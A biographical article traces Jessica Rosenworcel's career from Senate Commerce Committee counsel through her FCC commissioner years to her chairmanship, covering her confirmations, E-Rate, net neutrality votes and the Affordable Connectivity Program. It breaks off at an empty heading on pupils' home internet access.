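# Jessica Rosenworcel: from Senate Commerce Committee counsel to chair of the US Federal Communications Commission

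## Law practice, FCC staff work and the Senate Commerce Committee, 1997 to 2012

Jessica Rosenworcel is an American communications lawyer who sat on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that regulates telephone, broadcasting, cable, satellite and the airwaves, for most of the years from 2012 to 2025. She led it from January 2021 and was the first woman the Senate confirmed as its permanent chair. She has been executive director of the MIT Media Lab since September 2025. She was born in Boston in 1971 and grew up in and around Hartford, Connecticut. She studied economics and English at Wesleyan University and earned a law degree from New York University in 1997. She then spent about fifteen years as an adviser, with two at a law firm, eight on the FCC's staff and nearly five on the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee.

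### How the FCC works

Congress set up the FCC in 1934. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission* section, the president appoints five commissioners with the Senate's consent and designates one as chair. No more than three may come from the same party. In practice, the president's party usually holds three seats and the other party two, and presidents often nominate one person from each party at the same time. Commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, so one seat normally comes up each year, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012). Seats can stay vacant for long periods. Only three commissioners were serving in February 2026, when Brookings (2026) hosted one of them, Olivia Trusty.

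NTIA's *Federal Communications Commission (FCC)* describes the chair as the agency's chief executive. The chair therefore runs the staff and decides what comes up for a vote, but has only one vote, like every other commissioner.

A new FCC rule usually starts as a notice of proposed rulemaking, in which the commissioners set out a possible rule and ask for written comments. The proposal is not binding. Only a final order changes the rules, and the commissioners can also use one to close the matter without a change. (These definitions come from the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), which calls a final order a "report and order".) If the agency does not yet know what it wants, it can first issue a notice of inquiry, which asks for information and ideas without proposing a rule. In *The Rulemaking Process*, Silberthau, an FCC staff lawyer, treats proposal,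 comment and order as the normal sequence and the inquiry as an occasional addition.

In a declaratory ruling, the commissioners state what an existing law or rule already covers instead of writing a new rule. The FCC often issues these rulings, including more than a dozen since 2008 in its proceeding on the 1991 law that restricts automated calls.

### Law firm and FCC staff, 1997 to 2007

Rosenworcel's first job after law school was as a communications associate at Drinker Biddle & Reath in Washington. According to the résumé she filed with the Senate Commerce Committee in 2021, she drafted merger documents there for the privatisation of a state-owned telephone company and prepared an application for a licence to export encryption technology for cable modems.

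In 1999 she moved to the FCC's Common Carrier Bureau, the office that dealt with telephone companies. She managed teams that drafted decisions on broadband deployment and on competitors' entry into local and long-distance markets. Under section 271 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the regional Bell companies, which had inherited AT&T's local monopolies, could sell long-distance service to their own local customers only after the FCC found that they had opened their networks to rivals. In 2002 MIT Press published a book chapter by Rosenworcel and Daniel Shiman on how well section 271 had worked in its first five years.

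That year the Wireline Competition Bureau took over the old bureau's work, and she became legal counsel to its chief. She advised on broadband and on universal service, the policy of making affordable telephone service available everywhere, with the cost spread across customers' bills. She also taught telecommunications workshops for Latvia's economic ministry on behalf of the World Bank.

In 2003, Rosenworcel joined the office of Commissioner Michael Copps. Like other commissioners' advisers, she read the drafts that the chair circulated, negotiated changes and recommended how to vote. She also wrote speeches and Senate testimony for Copps. At first she handled competition and universal service, including E-Rate, the federal programme that discounts internet service for schools and libraries. From 2006, as senior legal adviser, she covered television, radio and cable and managed the office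 staff.

Copps was the senior Democrat on a commission with a Republican majority, so much of the job was arguing for positions that lost. Rockefeller (2012), in *Tribute to Commissioner Michael Copps*, recalled that Copps had earned a doctorate in US history and taught in New Orleans. Copps thought the agency approved mergers too readily and asked too little of broadcasters. "You send a postcard and get a license," he complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Michael Copps frets over media landscape as he prepares to leave FCC* (2011). Stations then renewed their licences every eight years. He said they had once had to renew every three years, with full reports on their news and public-affairs work.

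In HuffPost's 2015 profile *How Jessica Rosenworcel Is Shaping Our Digital Future*, Rosenworcel praised Copps's "deeply held values about what is essential in communications" and said she had learned a great deal from him. Her written answers to senators in 2011 are a more specific guide to his influence. Asked about newspapers that own broadcast stations in the same market, she named localism, competition and diversity as the FCC's guiding principles and wanted the agency to consider the effect on local news. She also wanted it to study contracts by which television stations share staff and programming, in case they were a way around the ownership limits. Copps had focused on the same subjects, but she discussed them more cautiously. In Next TV's *An Exit Interview With Michael Copps*, he said she would make an excellent commissioner, "infused with the public interest".

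### Counsel to the Senate Commerce Committee, 2007 to 2012

The Senate Commerce Committee writes communications law and oversees the FCC. Its counsel are staff lawyers who plan hearings, draft bills, look for the votes to pass them, and advise the senators, who make the decisions. Rosenworcel was senior communications counsel to the committee's Democrats, first under Daniel Inouye of Hawaii and then, from 2009, under Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia. In a December 2024 interview with NYU Law, *Jessica Rosenworcel ’97 looks back at her term as FCC chair*, she remembered the job as an education in "how to get things done, which is not easy in Congress".

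The digital television transition took up much of her early time there. Stations were due to switch off their analogue signals in February 2009, and anyone using an old set with an aerial would lose the picture without a converter box. She organised hearings on the switch for Inouye. She later worked for Rockefeller on the DTV Delay Act, which moved the deadline to June 2009.

The transition to digital television also freed spectrum (the radio frequencies that carry wireless signals). Digital broadcasts need less of it, so broadcasters gave up some frequencies, which the FCC could auction to mobile companies. By 2011 the committee wanted to go further with "incentive auctions", in which a television station could voluntarily give up its channel for a share of the proceeds. Rosenworcel supported making more spectrum available but told senators it would be foolish to rely on auctions alone.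 She also wanted money and effort to go into using the existing airwaves more efficiently.

She worked on two laws that dealt with rural broadband. The Broadband Data Improvement Act of 2008 was meant to find out who had service and who did not. The economic stimulus law of 2009 included a grant programme for broadband projects, the Broadband Technology Opportunities Program. When Senator Mark Begich of Alaska later asked her how to spend universal service money, she said that data on who had service now existed and that the first goal should be to reach rural places with none.

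Her best-documented Senate work was on a network for first responders. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, police and firefighters in New York had struggled to talk to one another by radio. Rockefeller's bill, the Public Safety Spectrum and Wireless Innovation Act, aimed to give first responders a single national wireless broadband network. It would give public safety agencies airwaves called the D block, which mobile companies also wanted, and pay for construction with the proceeds of incentive auctions. Rockefeller expected about $5.6 billion to be left over for reducing the deficit. The committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 4, but it then stalled.

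A staff lawyer's contribution to a law is hard to measure, but in this case there is testimony from the other party. At Rosenworcel's confirmation hearing, printed as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations of Jessica Rosenworcel and Ajit Pai to the Federal Communications Commission* (2012), Kay Bailey Hutchison of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, said the House was coming round on the D block and gave much of the credit to Rockefeller and Rosenworcel. The work was also personal for Rosenworcel, who had lost a relative in the Twin Towers, HuffPost reported. In February 2012 Congress included the network in a larger tax and jobs law, which assigned it the D block and created the First Responder Network Authority, or FirstNet, to build it.

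### The hearing of 30 November 2011

President Obama nominated Rosenworcel on 1 November 2011, together with Ajit Pai, a Republican lawyer who had also worked at the FCC and in the Senate. Four weeks later she had her confirmation hearing before the Senate Commerce Committee, where she worked. She received lavish praise, some of it a farewell to a colleague, and Rockefeller called her "very hard to defeat in an argument of any sort". Her own statement and her answers to the Republicans are more informative.

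She told the senators that communications technology was changing faster than law could follow, and that "a little humility helps". She then named four values which, in her view, the Communications Act obliges the FCC to honour whatever the technology: public safety; universal service, meaning first-rate communications for people wherever they live; competitive markets, as the best route to innovation; and consumer protection, including clear information for buyers and help for parents with what their children watch. The FCC later unanimously adopted the same four as principles for moving the telephone network to broadband. She set them out at this hearing, earlier than the December 2012 speech that the Benton Institute commentary *FCC Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel And the Mantle of Michael Copps* gives as their source.

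Jim DeMint of South Carolina had also asked for humility, but he meant that the FCC should do less because it could not know the future. He wanted "humble public servants and not activist agents", and warned that an overregulating agency was a bigger threat to investment than any internet company. Rosenworcel accepted that the future was uncertain but held that communications services still had duties to the public. In a written answer to Maria Cantwell of Washington, she favoured a "light-touch approach" to new internet-based services, but added that a service sold as a replacement for the telephone should still let people make emergency calls.

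Hutchison said that if the statutes were out of date, Congress should update them and the FCC should not "contort" them. She was referring to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must not block, slow or charge extra to favour lawful traffic. The FCC had adopted net neutrality rules in December 2010 without placing broadband under Title II, the part of the Communications Act for common carriers, which must serve everyone on fair terms. It had left that option open, and Hutchison asked whether there was any value in doing so. Rosenworcel replied that the FCC had treated broadband as a more lightly regulated service for nearly a decade, and that she would follow the federal appeals court then reviewing the rules. Patrick Toomey of Pennsylvania asked whether she had an opinion of her own if the court said nothing about Title II. She said only that the commission would have to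 follow the court, while Pai admitted to "some concerns" about Title II. The hearing therefore gave senators very little basis for predicting her later votes.

Rosenworcel was more forthcoming on mergers. Hutchison disliked the FCC's habit of attaching unrelated conditions to merger approvals, and Rosenworcel agreed that conditions should be "rationally related to the transaction". She told Roy Blunt of Missouri that she did not support bringing back the Fairness Doctrine, an old rule that required broadcasters to air opposing views. She answered "Yes" when Rockefeller asked both nominees to promise support for E-Rate, which he had helped found.

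### The Grassley hold and confirmation

A dispute between the FCC and Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa, rather than any of these disagreements, delayed her confirmation. The Senate approves most nominations by unanimous consent, so a single senator can stall one by giving notice of an objection, called a hold, unless the leadership is willing to use floor time on it. Grassley (2011) announced his hold in *Objection to FCC Nominations* on 3 November, two days after the president sent the nominations to the Senate.

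Grassley wanted documents about LightSquared, a company that planned a national wireless broadband network, and its backer Harbinger Capital. The FCC had granted LightSquared a waiver, which Grassley suspected it had rushed, and GPS users feared interference. He had asked for the agency's papers in April, July and September 2011, and the FCC had refused on the ground that he did not chair a committee with authority over it. By his count, that rule excluded 99.6 percent of Congress. Nothing in his complaint concerned the record of Rosenworcel, who had left the FCC in 2007. The nominations gave him leverage because the agency wanted them and he could block them.

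The Commerce Committee approved both nominees in December, but Grassley kept his hold in place even after government engineers found practically no way to prevent the interference and the FCC moved to withdraw the waiver, according to Next TV's *Grassley Aide on Threatened FCC Hold*. Fred Upton, unlike Grassley, chaired a committee with authority over the FCC, so the agency gave documents to him in the House, and he passed them on. Next TV's *FCC Will Turn Over More LightSquared Documents* reports that a Grassley aide dismissed the first 13,000 pages as material already released to others. More documents followed, and on Friday 27 April 2012, a year to the day after his first letter, Grassley said he would lift the hold. He still had many questions about how the FCC had acted (Cablefax, 2012).

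On 7 May the Senate confirmed Rosenworcel and Pai together without a roll call. The Congressional Record's *Nominations of Ajit Varadaraj Pai and Jessica Rosenworcel* (2012) shows that the majority leader asked for consent and nobody objected, though some accounts call the vote unanimous. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona, a Republican who had supported both, complained that the Senate had kept them waiting for reasons unrelated to them.

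She took office on 11 May, in the seat Copps had left. Her five-year term counted from 1 July 2010, so she had little more than three years left. *Senate Confirms FCC Nominees Rosenworcel and Pai* (2012), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out that the chair had needed only one other vote to pass anything while the commission had three members. The two arrivals brought it to five, so the chair now needed two other votes.

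## FCC commissioner under three chairs, 2012 to 2021

Julius Genachowski, a Democrat, chaired the FCC when Rosenworcel arrived. As a commissioner, she did not control the agenda, but over the next eight and a half years she asked for changes before voting, voted no and published dissents, and took her arguments to Congress and the newspapers. She served in a Democratic majority at first and in the minority from 2017.

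Rosenworcel gave her first speech in office, in August 2012, to a conference of public-safety communications officials, and she often talked about the 911 call centres she had visited, according to NPSTC's *Senate Fails to Confirm Rosenworcel for Another Term* (2016). In *Statement of Jessica Rosenworcel* (2015), she listed what the agency had done in her first term, starting with stronger 911 service.

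Rockefeller wanted her to succeed Genachowski as chair. In a letter of 22 March 2013 that carried 37 senators' names, he asked President Obama to "seriously" consider her. The senators argued that a sitting commissioner with support in both parties could take over quickly in the middle of several large proceedings, as Eggerton reported in *Rockefeller Makes Pitch for Rosenworcel*. She would also have been the first woman in the post. But Obama would have had to pass over Mignon Clyburn, the more senior Democratic commissioner, as the Benton Institute's *Senate Democrats back Rosenworcel for FCC chief* noted. He chose Tom Wheeler, a former head of the cable and wireless industries' trade associations. Rockefeller said he respected the decision, in a statement that Next TV's *Rockefeller 'Respects' Choice of Wheeler* said "neither buried nor praised the nominee".

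### The homework gap and E-Rate

Rosenworcel's best-known phrase, the "homework gap", dates from Wheeler's time as chair. She explained it to the Senate in March 2015, in *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel* (2015). Roughly seven in ten teachers set homework that required broadband, but as many as one in three households did not subscribe to broadband at any speed. The homework gap affected students who were set such homework but had no broadband subscription at home. She added that a smartphone did not close the gap, because nobody wants to research and type a paper on a phone. One of her examples was Pinconning, a small town in Michigan where parents reportedly drove their children to a fast-food restaurant to get online, and those who could not afford the food worked in the car park.

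The one-in-three figure covered all households, including those without pupils. The following month, the Pew Research Center published a narrower figure, reporting that about 5 million households with school-age children had no high-speed internet at home. Rosenworcel used that number from then on. It came from 2013 Census data, and Pew Research Center (2018) found a comparable share in 2015 data, with the widest gaps among low-income black and Hispanic families. Neither figure measures how many of those children had teachers who set online homework, so the exact number who had such homework but no high-speed internet at home is unknown.

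She started with E-Rate, which is funded by charges that telephone companies pass on to their customers. The FCC had capped the programme at $2.25 billion a year in 1997 and did not begin adjusting the cap for inflation until 2010. By 2014 the cap was about $2.4 billion, roughly half of what schools and libraries were requesting. "This is big—because here comes E-Rate 2.0," she said in July 2013, when the FCC proposed an overhaul (*Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel* (2013)).

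Rosenworcel wanted more money for E-Rate each year, but Wheeler wanted to reform the programme first. He thought it "would be a mistake to simply add money" to a programme designed in the 1990s, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reforms and Modernizes the E-rate*. His order of July 2014 moved funds away from old services such as paging and put $1 billion a year into Wi-Fi for two years. Both Republicans opposed it, so he needed both Democrats, and he got them only through what The Hill, quoted by INFOdocket (2014), called an eleventh-hour compromise. Even then, Rosenworcel concurred only in part, voting for the order without endorsing all of it. The commission also asked for comments on E-Rate's long-term funding, which left open the possibility of the higher cap she wanted.

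Five months later, on 11 December 2014, the three Democrats outvoted the two Republicans and raised the cap by $1.5 billion, to $3.9 billion a year. They also let schools build their own fibre connections where that was cheaper. The agency estimated that the increase would cost at most $1.90 a year per phone line, or less than $6 per household (Cavanagh, 2014, *FCC Approves Major E-Rate Funding Increase on Party-Line Vote*). Ajit Pai, one of the two Republicans, said the FCC was pouring money "into a broken system". In his published dissent, he pointed out that the rate at which phone companies paid into the universal service fund had risen from 9.5 to 16.1 percent under Obama and could pass 20 percent the next year. Both sets of figures can be right, since the increase added a small sum per household to a charge that was already rising.

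Funds For Learning, a company that helps schools apply for E-Rate, wrote that the reform might not have happened without Rosenworcel, and Rockefeller called her a "tireless champion" of the programme in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller Commends FCC Vote to Raise E-Rate Funding Cap*. Both were sympathetic to her, so the July bargaining is better evidence that she had influence, though Wheeler had always said he would consider the funding once he had fixed the rules.

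E-Rate paid for connections at schools and libraries, so it did not directly help children get online at home. Rosenworcel said so on the day of the December vote, and in 2015 she asked the FCC to modernise its support for low-income households, especially those with school-age children.

### Wi-Fi and the set-top box

Rosenworcel also wanted more Wi-Fi to help close the homework gap. Wi-Fi runs on unlicensed spectrum, which anyone with an approved device may share, whereas a mobile company that wins a licence at auction has exclusive use of its frequencies. Congress and the FCC talked mostly about licensed spectrum, which raises money for the Treasury. In 2015 Rosenworcel told senators that the main Wi-Fi band, at 2.4 GHz, was getting crowded, and that mobile networks were shifting nearly half of their data connections onto unlicensed frequencies. She put the economic value of unlicensed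 spectrum at more than $140 billion a year and asked the FCC to look at opening 5850 to 5925 MHz. She also proposed a "Wi-Fi dividend", which would require any plan to release licensed spectrum to include some unlicensed spectrum.

In 2016, Rosenworcel withheld the deciding vote on FCC chair Wheeler's plan to let pay-television subscribers watch through apps on devices of their choice. Nearly all subscribers rented a set-top box, at an average of $231 a year. Wheeler's revised plan included a new body to oversee licensing between television companies and device makers. Rosenworcel told a Senate hearing that she had "some problems" with that body and doubted that the FCC had the authority to create it. Wheeler promised to work with her on changes (Fortune's *Why the FCC Chair Says Set-Top Box Reform Proposal Could Change*, 2016). Two weeks later he still lacked a third vote, and the FCC took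 the item off the agenda 20 minutes before the meeting (Next TV's *Set-Top Box Proposal Pulled From FCC Meeting*). The commission never adopted the plan.

### Net neutrality and the vote of February 2015

An internet provider carries the traffic between its customers and every site they visit. Without net neutrality rules, it could block a site, slow down a video service that competes with its own television package (throttling), or charge companies for faster delivery than their rivals get (paid prioritisation).

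The FCC's power to impose such rules depends on how it classifies broadband. The Communications Act distinguishes telecommunications services, which are common carriers under Title II, from information services, which the FCC can regulate only lightly under Title I. The FCC had long classified broadband as an information service. In January 2014 the federal appeals court whose decision Rosenworcel had promised in 2011 to follow struck down the FCC's bans on blocking and discrimination. The judges reasoned that the agency could not impose common carrier duties on companies it had not classified as common carriers. The FCC could write weaker rules or move broadband to Title II.

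About four million people wrote to the FCC about what it should do next. On 26 February 2015 Wheeler, Clyburn and Rosenworcel voted to reclassify broadband under Title II and ban all three practices; Pai and Michael O'Rielly voted against. Rosenworcel said the agency had a duty to protect the internet as a platform for free speech: "It is our printing press. It is our town square." In 2016 the appeals court upheld the rules in full.

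Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, argued that the commission's three Democrats had flouted the rule of law in a series of 3–2 decisions, and that none of them would have passed without Rosenworcel's vote. By then the Senate was deciding whether she could stay on the commission.

### How she lost her seat

Her first term ended on 30 June 2015. A commissioner whose term has expired may stay until a successor takes over, but no later than the end of the next session of Congress. For Rosenworcel, that was the 2016 session, which formally ended when a new Congress met on 3 January 2017.

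Democrats said that in December 2014, when they still controlled the Senate, they agreed to confirm O'Rielly without the customary Democratic nominee alongside him. In return, they said, Mitch McConnell, who was about to become majority leader, would have Rosenworcel confirmed early in 2015. Obama renominated her in May 2015, and the Commerce Committee approved her by voice vote that December, but McConnell did not bring her nomination to the floor.

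Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, retaliated by blocking telecommunications bills, including the MOBILE NOW Act, which was meant to free more spectrum for mobile broadband. In the Congressional Record (2016) for 27 September, Reid accused McConnell and John Thune, the Commerce Committee's Republican chairman, of breaking their word, and challenged anyone to deny it. Thune neither confirmed nor denied the promise. He said he had done everything he could in committee and did not control the floor, and pointed out that the bill Reid was blocking contained many of Rosenworcel's own ideas.

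The public explanation for the delay was that Wheeler would not say whether he would leave. A chair normally leaves when the other party wins the White House, but Wheeler's term as a commissioner ran to June 2018. Some Republicans wanted him to commit to leaving before they confirmed Rosenworcel, Thune said in Morning Consult's *Rosenworcel Nomination Caught Up in End-Game Chess Match* (2016). After Donald Trump's victory in November, Democrats would keep a 3–2 majority under a Republican president if the Senate confirmed Rosenworcel and Wheeler stayed. If she stayed and he left, the commission would be tied at 2–2 until another Republican arrived. If both left, Republicans would have a 2–1 majority at once.

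In early December Wheeler offered to resign immediately if that would get Rosenworcel confirmed. Thune replied that it was too late, because some Republicans would still object and overriding them would take several days, according to Morning Consult's *Thune Throws in Towel on Rosenworcel Vote Despite Wheeler Pledge* (2016). An aide to Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin said Johnson wanted a 2–1 Republican majority so that the FCC could start undoing its broadband rules. A source told a reporter, whose account NPSTC carried, that McConnell circulated a motion to force a vote but never filed it.

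Wheeler's silence about leaving may well explain why the nomination stalled for most of 2016, but it cannot explain why the Senate still did not vote after he offered to go. Little time remained by then, though McConnell had already had a year to schedule a vote. The wish for a Republican majority on the commission best fits the inaction of the last weeks, and nobody involved seems to have objected much to Rosenworcel herself. The Senate finished its work on 10 December. Wheeler announced on 15 December that he would leave on 20 January, and Rosenworcel left on 3 January 2017.

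### The return

Obama sent her name to the Senate again the next day, and Trump withdrew it on 28 February. Late on 13 June, Trump nominated her himself, as Fortune's *Trump Nominates Democrat to Return to FCC Post* (2017) reported. Under the three-seat limit, Republicans could take only one of the two empty seats. Pai was now chair, and Trump was also nominating Brendan Carr, a Republican who was the FCC's general counsel. Confirming Carr and Rosenworcel would give Republicans a secure 3–2 majority. Radio World also quoted Thune as hoping the Senate would now pass six bills that had waited on her confirmation.

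At the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing in July, Thune supported her, and Bill Nelson of Florida, the senior Democrat, said she had travelled "a long and winding road" (printed in 2019 as *Nomination to the Federal Communications Commission*). The Senate confirmed her on 3 August 2017, returning her to her old seat for the rest of its term, which ran to 30 June 2020.

### The repeal of December 2017

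Four months after Rosenworcel returned, Pai brought the repeal of the 2015 rules to a vote. The order moved broadband back to Title I and dropped the bans. Providers still had to disclose how they managed traffic, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer-protection agency, regained its authority over them.

In *Statement of Chairman Ajit Pai*, Pai argued that there had been no problem to solve in 2015. He said the internet had grown up under light regulation, and people complained far more about lacking access or competition than about blocked sites. In his view, Title II had made access and competition worse because investment in high-speed networks had fallen by billions of dollars, the first such fall outside a recession in the internet era. He was especially worried about small providers, citing a survey by their trade association in which over 80 percent of members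 said they had incurred extra costs, delayed or reduced expansion or services, or set aside money for compliance. The timing of the fall does not prove that Title II caused it, and the companies surveyed had an interest in reporting harm. But Rosenworcel's dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel, Dissenting* (2017), did not address the investment figures.

Rosenworcel asked who would protect customers once the net neutrality rules were gone. She argued that competition would not, because half of households had no choice of broadband provider, according to the FCC's own data. She thought the FTC was a poor substitute, since a provider could escape an accusation of deception by adding a line to its terms of service, and a start-up might be out of business before a case ended. The states could do little because the order repealing the rules also overrode their consumer-protection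 rules. California still passed its own net neutrality law the next year, and she thanked the state for it. She and Pai disagreed largely about timing. He was content to punish bad conduct after it happened, and she expected that to be too late for the companies it hurt.

The rest of her dissent was about the public comments. The FCC had received nearly 24 million, more than ever before. She said that two million of them used stolen identities, half a million came from Russian addresses, and 50,000 consumer complaints were missing from the record. Nineteen state attorneys general had asked the FCC to postpone the vote and investigate. These figures were a good reason to distrust the record, but they don't show which side filed the fakes. The FCC had also blamed trouble with its comment system on a deliberate flood of traffic, but its inspector general found in 2018 that no such attack had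 happened. Rosenworcel said that people trying to comment had overwhelmed the site.

The repeal passed 3–2. A court later sent some questions back to the agency. In October 2020 the majority confirmed the repeal, and Rosenworcel dissented again. She restored the rules as chair in 2024, but a court struck them down in January 2025.

### Articles and dissents in the minority

Now that her vote could rarely change a result, Rosenworcel wrote more for the public. The publication list she gave the Senate Commerce Committee in 2021 has 11 articles from her first term and 29 from October 2017 through 2020. Some appealed for help, such as her November 2017 Los Angeles Times piece, "I'm on the FCC. Please Stop Us from Killing Net Neutrality."

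Rosenworcel was good at finding audiences for dry policy subjects. She published four articles in 17 days in June 2018, when Pai's FCC was considering cuts to Lifeline, which discounts phone and internet service for poor households. She wrote about veterans in Military Times, domestic violence survivors in Bustle, homeless LGBT teenagers in the Advocate and Puerto Ricans in the Orlando Sentinel.

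Other articles criticized the agency's performance. In April 2020 she disputed its broadband figures on CNN's site under the title "Our Agency Says All Americans are Gaining Advanced Internet Access. It's Wrong." An agency that counts a household as served has little reason to spend money on connecting it. In 2019 she and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts complained in the Boston Globe that the FCC was slow to act while bounty hunters bought data on people's locations. She also blamed the White House, arguing in Politico in 2018 that tariffs from the trade war with China could add hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost of wireless equipment just as the government said it wanted to win the race to build 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. The Benton Institute's *FCC Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel* collects this and other statements from that year.

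In July 2018, Rosenworcel voted with Pai to send Sinclair Broadcasting's proposed purchase of Tribune Media to a hearing, but she complained that the FCC had "custom built" too many of its media policies to suit Sinclair.

Rosenworcel remained concerned with the homework gap throughout this period. In 2018 she and Representative Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed that E-Rate pay for Wi-Fi on school buses, so pupils with long rides could work on the way home. On 17 March 2020, as schools were closing for the pandemic, she called in The Verge for the FCC to send schools Wi-Fi hotspots for pupils who had no internet connection at home.

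## Leading the FCC, 2021 to 2025

President Biden made Rosenworcel acting chair in January 2021, after Pai left with the Trump administration. She was the second woman to run the agency, after Mignon Clyburn, who was acting chair for a few months in 2013 between Genachowski and Wheeler. On 26 October 2021 Biden designated Rosenworcel permanent chair and nominated her for another term, which the Senate confirmed. She was the first woman to be permanent chair.

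Rosenworcel's term had expired in June 2020, and without a new one she could stay only until the 2021 session of Congress ended. Biden had waited more than nine months to nominate anyone (Shepardson, 2021, *Senate confirms Rosenworcel to new term on US FCC*). The Senate confirmed her on 7 December by 68 votes to 31. If it had let her nomination lapse again, Republicans would have had a 2–1 majority on the commission under a Democratic president. Thune had supported her in 2017 but now opposed her because she wanted to restore the net neutrality rules, according to Urgent Communications' *Senate confirms Jessica Rosenworcel to a third FCC term*.

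### Two Democrats and two Republicans

The commission was evenly split after her confirmation, with Rosenworcel and Geoffrey Starks as its Democrats and Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington as its Republicans. A tied vote fails, so she needed at least one Republican vote to pass anything. Bloomberg Law's *Senate Confirms Jessica Rosenworcel to Lead FCC for New Term* (2021) noted that the split held up net neutrality in particular.

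In October 2021, Biden nominated Gigi Sohn, a longtime net neutrality advocate who had advised Wheeler, for the fifth seat. Republicans objected to her past criticism of Fox News and the police, among other things, and the Senate never voted on her. She withdrew in March 2023 after Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat, announced that he opposed her. Sohn blamed a campaign by cable and media lobbyists. Biden then nominated Anna Gomez, a telecommunications lawyer with long government experience. The Senate confirmed Gomez in September 2023, so Rosenworcel had a Democratic majority for only about 16 months of her four years as chair.

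When the Senate confirmed Rosenworcel, Carr issued a statement praising her work on the digital divide, telehealth and network security (FCC, 2021). He later became her main opponent on the commission and then succeeded her as chair.

### Network security and the Cyber Trust Mark

The commissioners agreed most easily on security. Between October 2021 and March 2022 the commission revoked Chinese state-owned carriers' authority to provide telephone service in the United States. In November 2022 all four commissioners voted to stop approving new equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies that the government considered a security risk.

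Equipment already in use was harder to deal with. Congress had provided $1.9 billion to help small carriers replace their Huawei and ZTE gear, but replacing it would cost about $5 billion. Rosenworcel repeatedly asked for the rest, and in December 2024 Congress agreed to cover it.

Carr has gone further than she did on Chinese equipment, but he undid one of her last security measures. After Chinese hackers broke into several American telephone companies, the FCC ruled in January 2025 that a 1994 wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks against intruders. Carr's commission voted 2–1 in November 2025 to withdraw that ruling, with Gomez dissenting. Carr called the ruling unlawful and ineffective and preferred to rely on steps the companies had agreed to take.

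The Cyber Trust Mark is a label for internet-connected household products such as cameras and baby monitors. Rosenworcel compared it to Energy Star, the government's label for efficient appliances. To get the label, a manufacturer must have its product tested by an accredited laboratory against federal cybersecurity criteria. Shoppers can scan a code on the packaging to find out, for example, how long the company will supply security updates. The commission approved the program unanimously in March 2024.

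The scheme's obvious weakness is that it is voluntary, so the maker of a badly secured camera can choose not to apply. Supporters hoped shoppers and retailers would come to prefer labelled products, but that depends on enough companies taking part. The labelling rules stayed in place when the FCC cleaned up its rulebook in August 2025, as its *Delete, Delete, Delete* (2025) shows. But Carr had opened an investigation into the Chinese ties of UL Solutions, the testing company that was to administer the scheme, and UL gave up the role in December 2025.

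### The Space Bureau

Companies need the FCC's permission to use the airwaves for any satellite that serves American customers. In November 2022, when companies had asked to launch some 64,000 new satellites, Rosenworcel announced that she would split the agency's International Bureau into a Space Bureau and a smaller Office of International Affairs. She wanted more specialist staff and faster decisions. The commission approved the change without dissent, and the Space Bureau opened in April 2023.

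The commissioners had also voted in September 2022 to require operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of the end of their missions, instead of the 25 years allowed under the old guideline. Leaders of the House science committee from both parties had asked Rosenworcel to postpone the vote because they doubted that Congress had given the FCC authority over space debris. She thought waiting was riskier, since dead satellites can collide and scatter fragments for decades.

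Carr also wanted quicker licensing. In October 2025 his commission proposed replacing the satellite licensing rules altogether so it could approve routine applications much faster.

### The Affordable Connectivity Program

The largest programme Rosenworcel ran was an internet subsidy that Congress created. It began in May 2021 as the Emergency Broadband Benefit, a pandemic measure that paid up to $50 a month towards a low-income household's internet bill. The infrastructure law of November 2021 replaced it with the Affordable Connectivity Program and provided $14.2 billion. The new discount was up to $30 a month, or $75 on Tribal lands, according to MeriTalk's *White House, Broadband Providers Extend Price Cut as ACP Sunsets*. Households could also get a one-time discount on a laptop, desktop computer or tablet. Internet companies deducted the monthly discount from bills, and the FCC reimbursed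 them.

About 23 million households enrolled, roughly one in five in the country. California had 2.9 million of them and received nearly $1.7 billion, according to Broadband for All's *June 17, 2024 Update* (2024). The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Affordable Broadband Program Sputters to a Halt* (2024) cites an analysis of FCC data showing that about 14 percent of the households were rural.

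The programme ran out of money because so many households enrolled. Discounts of $30 each for 23 million households cost about $690 million a month, or more than $8 billion a year, and Congress had provided a fixed sum. The FCC stopped taking new applicants on 8 February 2024 and ended the discounts on 1 June, according to its *Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) Fact Sheet* (2024).

Rosenworcel wrote to Congress every month during the wind-down of the Affordable Connectivity Program to ask for more money. Converge Digest's *FCC Marks the End of the Affordable Connectivity Program* reports her argument that Lifeline, the older discount for poor households, could not fill the gap. Lifeline pays only $9.25 a month. A bipartisan bill would have added $7 billion, but it never came to a vote. CNN's *FCC ends affordable internet program due to lack of funds* attributes the lapse to Republicans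 in Congress, who ignored calls to approve the money. In a last letter, quoted in an article posted by the Office of Senator Peter Welch (2024), Rosenworcel called the program "the most successful broadband affordability program in our nation's history". More than a dozen internet companies promised to offer low-income households plans at $30 or less until the end of 2024.

In December 2023, Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and two senior House Republicans wrote to Rosenworcel that most of the Affordable Connectivity Program's money had gone to households that already had broadband. The FCC in effect replied in early 2024 by publishing a survey of recipients, in which 68 percent said they had previously had no internet service or only inconsistent service. Both claims can be true, because households with inconsistent service already had some. A family that was already paying for service may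 also have been about to cancel it, or cutting back on something else to keep it.

The number of people who dropped their service when the discount stopped matters more. Charter, the cable company with the most recipients (about five million), lost 149,000 internet customers in the second quarter of 2024 and mostly blamed the end of the programme. That small share of five million gives the critics some support. But the figure covers only the first weeks, when companies were working hard to keep these customers on cheaper plans, and it does not show what those who kept their service gave up to pay the bill.

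### Internet access for pupils at home

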